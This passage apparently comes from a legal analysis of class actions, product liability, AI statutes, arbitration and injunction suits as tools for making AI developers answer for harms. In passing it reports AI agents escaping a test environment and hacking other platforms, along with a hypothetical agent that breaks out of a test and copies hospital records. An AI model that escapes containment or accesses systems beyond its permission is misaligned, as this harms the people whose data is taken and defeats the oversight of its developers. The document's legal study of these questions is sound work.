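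Three foundations used the Dutch collective action procedure against TikTok, whose software chooses videos for each user. They complained mainly about its use of personal data, including children's. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court refused to hear their claims for non-material harm, such as distress, as part of the collective action, because that harm depended on each user's circumstances. Its reasoning was similar to that in *Lloyd v Google*, even though the Dutch procedure is designed for collective damages.

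In October 2025 an Amsterdam judge ruled in favor of Bits of Freedom, a digital rights foundation that had sued Meta over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The judge ordered Meta to give Dutch users an easy way to choose a feed not based on profiling, and to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled one. Although each user sees a different feed, the options for choosing one were the same for everyone. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it was not a final decision on the law.

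Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has taken a different view of harm from the one in *Lloyd*. In a November 2024 case about data that outsiders had scraped from Facebook, it held that losing control of personal data can be a harm in itself, and suggested that €100 might be appropriate compensation. If millions of people have suffered the same loss of control, they could each receive nearly the same payment. On this point, the definition of harm seems to matter more than the rules for group claims.

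### The new Product Liability Directive

People physically injured by an AI system will soon have a stronger claim in the EU. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, which settles for the EU a question that OpenAI is disputing in the American suits. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt. Consumer groups can also sue under the directive, because the Representative Actions Directive covers product liability.

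The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal data files. It does not compensate rejected job applicants or people who received bad investment advice. Claims over older products stay under the previous rules, so the directive will not help people harmed by GPT-4o in 2025. Companies and claimants may well argue over when an updated model counts as a new product.

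Claimants still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. It must presume causation if the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect. It may also have to presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

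In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of products has an abnormal risk of failure, a court may treat every product in the group as defective. Patients did not have to show that their own device would have failed. A court could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that randomly gives dangerous advice in a small share of conversations, since everyone uses the same model.

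Suppose a health chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a common drug 4% of the time, and 300 of its users go to the hospital with an overdose. One set of tests could establish the defect for all of them. An overdose is a typical result of wrong dosing advice, so a court would probably presume that the chatbot caused all 300 injuries. If transcripts show that 60 of the users received the correct dose, the company can rebut the presumption for them. The other 240 would win unless the company had another defense, such as proof that a user had ignored the advice. The company has to find the differences among users and prove that they matter, whereas an American court would normally leave that work to the injured users.

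In 2022 the European Commission proposed a similar rule for claims based on fault. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law still decides those claims. For customers like the brokerage's, the presumption might have settled whether the firm's bias had produced a particular recommendation, which replay could not do.

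## Whether private lawsuits can enforce AI safety rules

Lawsuits make AI safer mainly because developers that expect to pay for the harm their products cause have a financial reason to prevent it. That incentive is weakest when many people each lose a little and no court will let them sue together.

### What certification is worth as a deterrent

Suppose a developer can repair a fault in its chatbot for $10 million. If it does nothing, the fault will cost 200,000 users $300 each, or $60 million in total. If users who sue as a class have a 60% chance of winning, the developer can expect to pay $36 million, so the repair is the cheaper choice. But the users have to get the class certified first:

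| Chance that a court certifies the class | Developer's expected payment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $36 million | Repair the fault |
| 50% | $18 million | Repair the fault |
| 25% | $9 million | Leave it |
| 0%, with 20 users suing alone | $3,600 | Leave it |

If the chance of certification is below 28%, the developer saves money by leaving the fault in place. An argument about varying outputs that defeats certification three times out of four would give it that saving.

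Someone also has to discover the fault. A user who gets one bad answer may take it for a fluke, because chatbots' answers vary. If such faults are discovered only half the time, the expected payments halve, and the repair would pay for itself only if certification were at least 56% likely. Real companies also worry about legal fees, regulators and bad publicity, which add to the incentive to make the repair.

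Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action. If 1,000 copyright owners had sued separately and each had won $30,000, it would have paid $30 million, or 2% of that amount.

### Small harms and disasters

Class actions matter most for frequent, small harms such as overcharges, bad advice and leaked data. After a disaster, victims' claims are large enough that lawyers will take them individually, and the main limit on those lawsuits is how much the company can pay.

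Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and courts would award $5 million for each death. The damages would total $50 billion, for an expected harm of $50 million a year. If the developer's assets and insurance come to $20 billion, its expected liability is only $20 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $30 million a year would therefore be worth buying for society but not for the company, whether or not a court certified a class.

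The gap could be far larger for the worst disasters. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts collect some of the missing money before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages (an award beyond the victim's loss) to reflect the larger risk. In the example, the company could not pay for $30 billion of the harm, which amounts to $30 million a year. If three near misses reach court in a typical year, an extra $10 million in each would cover that amount. Weil would also hold developers of the most advanced models liable without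 proof of carelessness and require them to carry insurance.

Critics doubt that courts could estimate the risk well enough. If a court put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 when it was really 1 in 100,000, the extra damages would be a hundred times too high. Punitive damages also normally require proof of malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's loss will be constitutional, so an extra $10 million for a $500,000 loss would probably be struck down. Weil's logic is sound, but his proposal would need legislation and a better way of measuring risk than courts now have.

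Class actions could help with near misses. If an AI agent broke out of a test and copied the records of 500,000 hospital patients, costing each patient $40, hardly any of them would sue alone, but together they would have lost $20 million. They would also have a good case for certification, because one break-in exposed them all and it wouldn't matter that the agent might have behaved differently on another run.

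### Who may sue under the AI statutes

Most of the new laws on advanced AI do not give victims a right to sue. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, concerns the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty for a violation, which is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

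New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and likewise gives private citizens no right to sue. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028 and also appears to rely on the state for enforcement. Colorado's 2024 law instead required developers of certain AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Elon Musk's xAI sued to overturn the law, and the US Justice Department joined the suit (AI Law Wiki, *News May 07 2026*, 2026). Lawmakers have since narrowed the law.

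California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) do let individuals sue:

| Law | Who may sue | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney general | The developer broke a publishing or reporting duty, made a false statement about risk, or ignored its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation, for the state |
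| Colorado's 2024 act | Attorney general | The developer did not take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Penalties for the state |
| SB 243 (California) | Anyone injured by a violation | A violation and a resulting injury | The larger of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, a court order and legal fees |
| BIPA (Illinois) | Anyone whose data a company took unlawfully | The company collected a fingerprint or face scan without written consent | $1,000, or $5,000 if the company was reckless, a court order and legal fees |

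SB 243 covers companion chatbots. Among other things, operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and must warn that the product may be unsuitable for some minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* reported that the right to sue had drawn attention because it could lead to large damage claims.

The need to prove injury could make a class action under SB 243 difficult. If an operator left out the required warning, it left it out for everybody, so the violation is common to the class. But *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (AGORA, 2025) limits damages to people who suffered "injury in fact as a result of a violation." Each family may therefore have to show that the missing warning hurt them, which depends on what they would have done after reading it. Parents who paid for a subscription have the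 simplest argument, because they can say they would not have bought it if they had seen the warning.

Illinois courts read BIPA much more generously to plaintiffs. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's supreme court held that someone whose fingerprint a company took without consent can sue without proving any further harm. A judge can decide such a case from the company's consent forms, so the differences between class members hardly matter.

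Private suits could also help enforce SB 53's rules, but it is unclear who would bring them. If a developer reports an incident ten days late, its millions of users may all be a little less safe, but few could point to a loss. After *TransUnion*, a federal court would dismiss claims from users without a loss, even if the statute entitled each of them to $100, although state courts can set their own rules on injury. SB 53 gives a new right to sue only to employees responsible for safety whom a developer punishes for reporting dangers. This is sensible because they know about violations that outsiders cannot see.

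SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact. Victims of an accident could still sue for negligence and use the developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence.

### Putting the duty on the developer

Lawmakers can make group claims easier by placing liability on the developer of an AI system. Suppose a developer sells a lending model to 40 banks, each of which adjusts it and uses it on 1,500 applicants. If only the banks are liable for discrimination, the applicants need up to 40 lawsuits, each about one bank's settings. If the developer had a duty to test the model for bias, one court could decide for all 60,000 applicants whether it did.

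Colorado's 2024 act created such a duty, but private plaintiffs could not sue to enforce it. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission also considered making companies liable for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, customers will use to impersonate businesses or government agencies.

An upstream duty does not make every issue common to the class. An applicant seeking money would still have to show that the untested model led to a refusal, which brings back the problem in *Mobley v. Workday*. The developer might also have little control over the banks. If a bank told the model to favor certain neighborhoods, making the developer pay would punish the wrong company and give the bank less reason to be careful. A duty limited to what the developer can control, such as testing and instructions, would avoid most of this.

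### Liability without an outcome

Under per se liability, a company is liable for subjecting someone to a forbidden practice, whatever the outcome for that person. In *Baker v. CVS*, for example, Brendan Baker applied for a job with the pharmacy chain and had to answer questions on video. AI software from HireVue then assessed the recording, and Baker alleged that the software judged applicants' honesty. Massachusetts forbids employers to require a lie detector test as a condition of employment, and Baker argued that the software was one. A federal judge refused to dismiss the claim in 2024, and no court has ruled on class certification.

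If Baker is right about the software, CVS broke the law each time it put an applicant through the assessment. The violation would not depend on whether the software rated the applicant honest, whether a recruiter looked at the rating, or whether the same answers would have earned a different rating the next day. Baker therefore avoids the questions that trouble the Workday plaintiffs. Variation in the outputs could still matter indirectly if CVS showed that the software judged honesty for some jobs and not for others, but CVS could probably use its records to tell which applicants belonged to each group.

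The main objection is that the damages can far exceed the harm. Suppose a legislature banned financial chatbots that favor the firm's own products and set damages at $100 per customer. The brokerage in the worked example would owe $10 million to its 100,000 customers for a bias that cost them $500,000. Almost all software that makes decisions about people has some measurable bias, so penalizing any amount of it could also drive useful products off the market.

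In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) each time it scans a worker's finger without consent. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The next year, state lawmakers limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans. Under that limit, 9,500 workers at $5,000 each could recover about $47.5 million for each type of violation.

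Courts can also limit total damages. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a company had made 1.85 million illegal robocalls, which came to $925 million at the statutory minimum of $500 each. The Ninth Circuit held that total damages can be unconstitutionally large even when the amount for each call is acceptable, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this award was.

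Legislators can avoid most of the excess by choosing the amount more carefully. At $5 per customer, the brokerage would owe $500,000, which equals the harm it caused. The total would match proportional liability without any dispute over random draws. But most of those customers lost nothing, so the claim would probably have to go to state court. Lawmakers would also have to guess the average harm in advance, and $5 might be far too little for the next chatbot.

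### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

Many companies can use their terms of service to block a class action, without pointing to differences between users. The terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually and to give up the right to join a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued AT&T for charging them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. California law made many class-action waivers in consumer contracts unenforceable as unfair. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that law.

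*American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) is even more relevant to AI because it concerned the cost of experts. Merchants accused American Express of breaking antitrust law. They estimated that the expert analysis needed to prove it would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while the most any one of them could win was $38,549. The Court enforced the class-action waiver, reasoning that the merchants kept the right to pursue their claims even if it was not worth the expense. By the same reasoning, a waiver would bind a user who needed an expert to test a chatbot, even if the testing cost more than the user could win.

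OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included an arbitration clause and a class waiver, with 30 days to opt out. Such clauses have already reduced the size of AI classes, including Judge Lin's class of Tesla buyers.

A contract clause binds only people who agreed to it, and two 2026 rulings in California show that companies cannot always rely on one. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reported on one of them, in a proposed class action by a user of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The company's terms required users to sue in Texas, but the judge found that neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" of them. Courts use much the same test to decide whether a user accepted an arbitration clause. xAI can fix the problem for future users by redesigning either screen.

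The other ruling concerned ChatGPT users who said Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Microsoft failed to force them into arbitration but persuaded the judge to dismiss the proposed class's antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

Authors whose books a company copied, patients whose records an AI agent stole and people whom a chatbot user attacked have generally not accepted the developer's terms. Those terms therefore mainly restrict customers with small losses, who need class actions most.

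### Mass arbitration

Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once. The company usually has to pay most of the fees for each claim, so an arbitration clause meant to save money can become very expensive. In 2020 Judge Alsup, who later certified the authors' class against Anthropic, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. At $1,900 a case, the fees would come to about $9.5 million.

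Each arbitrator hears one person's claim, so differences between users' answers don't help the company. But each person has to sign up, and few do. In the earlier example, suppose 1% of the 200,000 users file claims and 60% of those win $300 each. The developer would pay $360,000 in damages and, at DoorDash's rate, $3.8 million in fees. That is far more than the $3,600 it would pay if 20 users sued individually, but still less than the $10 million the repair would cost.

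Companies have also rewritten their arbitration clauses. OpenAI's 2024 terms grouped similar claims from the same lawyers into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees per batch. If each batch cost $1,900, the fees in the example would fall from $3.8 million to $76,000, and mass arbitration would put much less pressure on the company. But in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce mass arbitration rules that let a few test cases bind later claimants who had no chance to take part in them. Batches in which every claimant takes part look easier to defend.

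Arbitration does less for safety than a trial. The hearings are private, so other users may never learn what the company's documents revealed, and one arbitrator's decision does not bind the next.

### Orders that need no damages class

A court can also order a company to change its conduct, which avoids questions about who lost what. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking an extreme version of such an order.

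The California nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best ones they had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from researching more capable systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

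The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The groups object to five practices, including building superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. Their complaint opens with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into another company's platform. It then describes attempts to hack a university library and an Australian health database.

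Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under California's Unfair Competition Law, but the California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that one person can seek an order protecting the general public without bringing a class action. The court also held that a company cannot use an arbitration clause to take that right away altogether. A chatbot user could therefore seek such an order even after accepting terms that rule out class actions.

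Plaintiffs must still have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a case brought by a doctors' association, as long as the spending was separate from the lawsuit. Federal courts became much stricter in 2024, when the US Supreme Court held that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing." Filing in state court was therefore probably essential.

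Random variation in the models hardly matters here, because the groups challenge the companies' conduct, not how a system treated a particular person. If anything, it helps the groups, because a company that cannot predict what its agents will do has trouble promising to keep them under control.

No California statute plainly forbids building a more capable AI model, so groups suing to stop this have to persuade a judge that it is a nuisance or an unfair practice. Much of their evidence consists of warnings by the companies' own executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A court would also need evidence about the risk from the particular systems it was asked to stop. Judges can decline to act under the state's unfair competition law when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy, and the companies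 will surely argue that these cases do.

A court order freezing AI capabilities would also be hard to enforce. A new model might write better code than its predecessor but give worse medical advice, and the judge would have to decide whether it was more capable overall. Developers outside the suit, including those in China, could continue their work. A complete freeze therefore seems unlikely.

A narrower order is easier to imagine. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida filed the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The timing does not prove that the request caused the pause.

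Private groups could try to enforce SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue over violations of many other laws, including some that give them no right to sue directly. If a developer ignored its published safety framework, a nonprofit could ask a judge to order the company to follow it. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, but SB 53 reserves only the penalty for the attorney general and preserves other remedies, so the nonprofit would have a reasonable argument. The judge would compare the company's conduct with its written commitments, a far more familiar task than deciding how capable AI should become.
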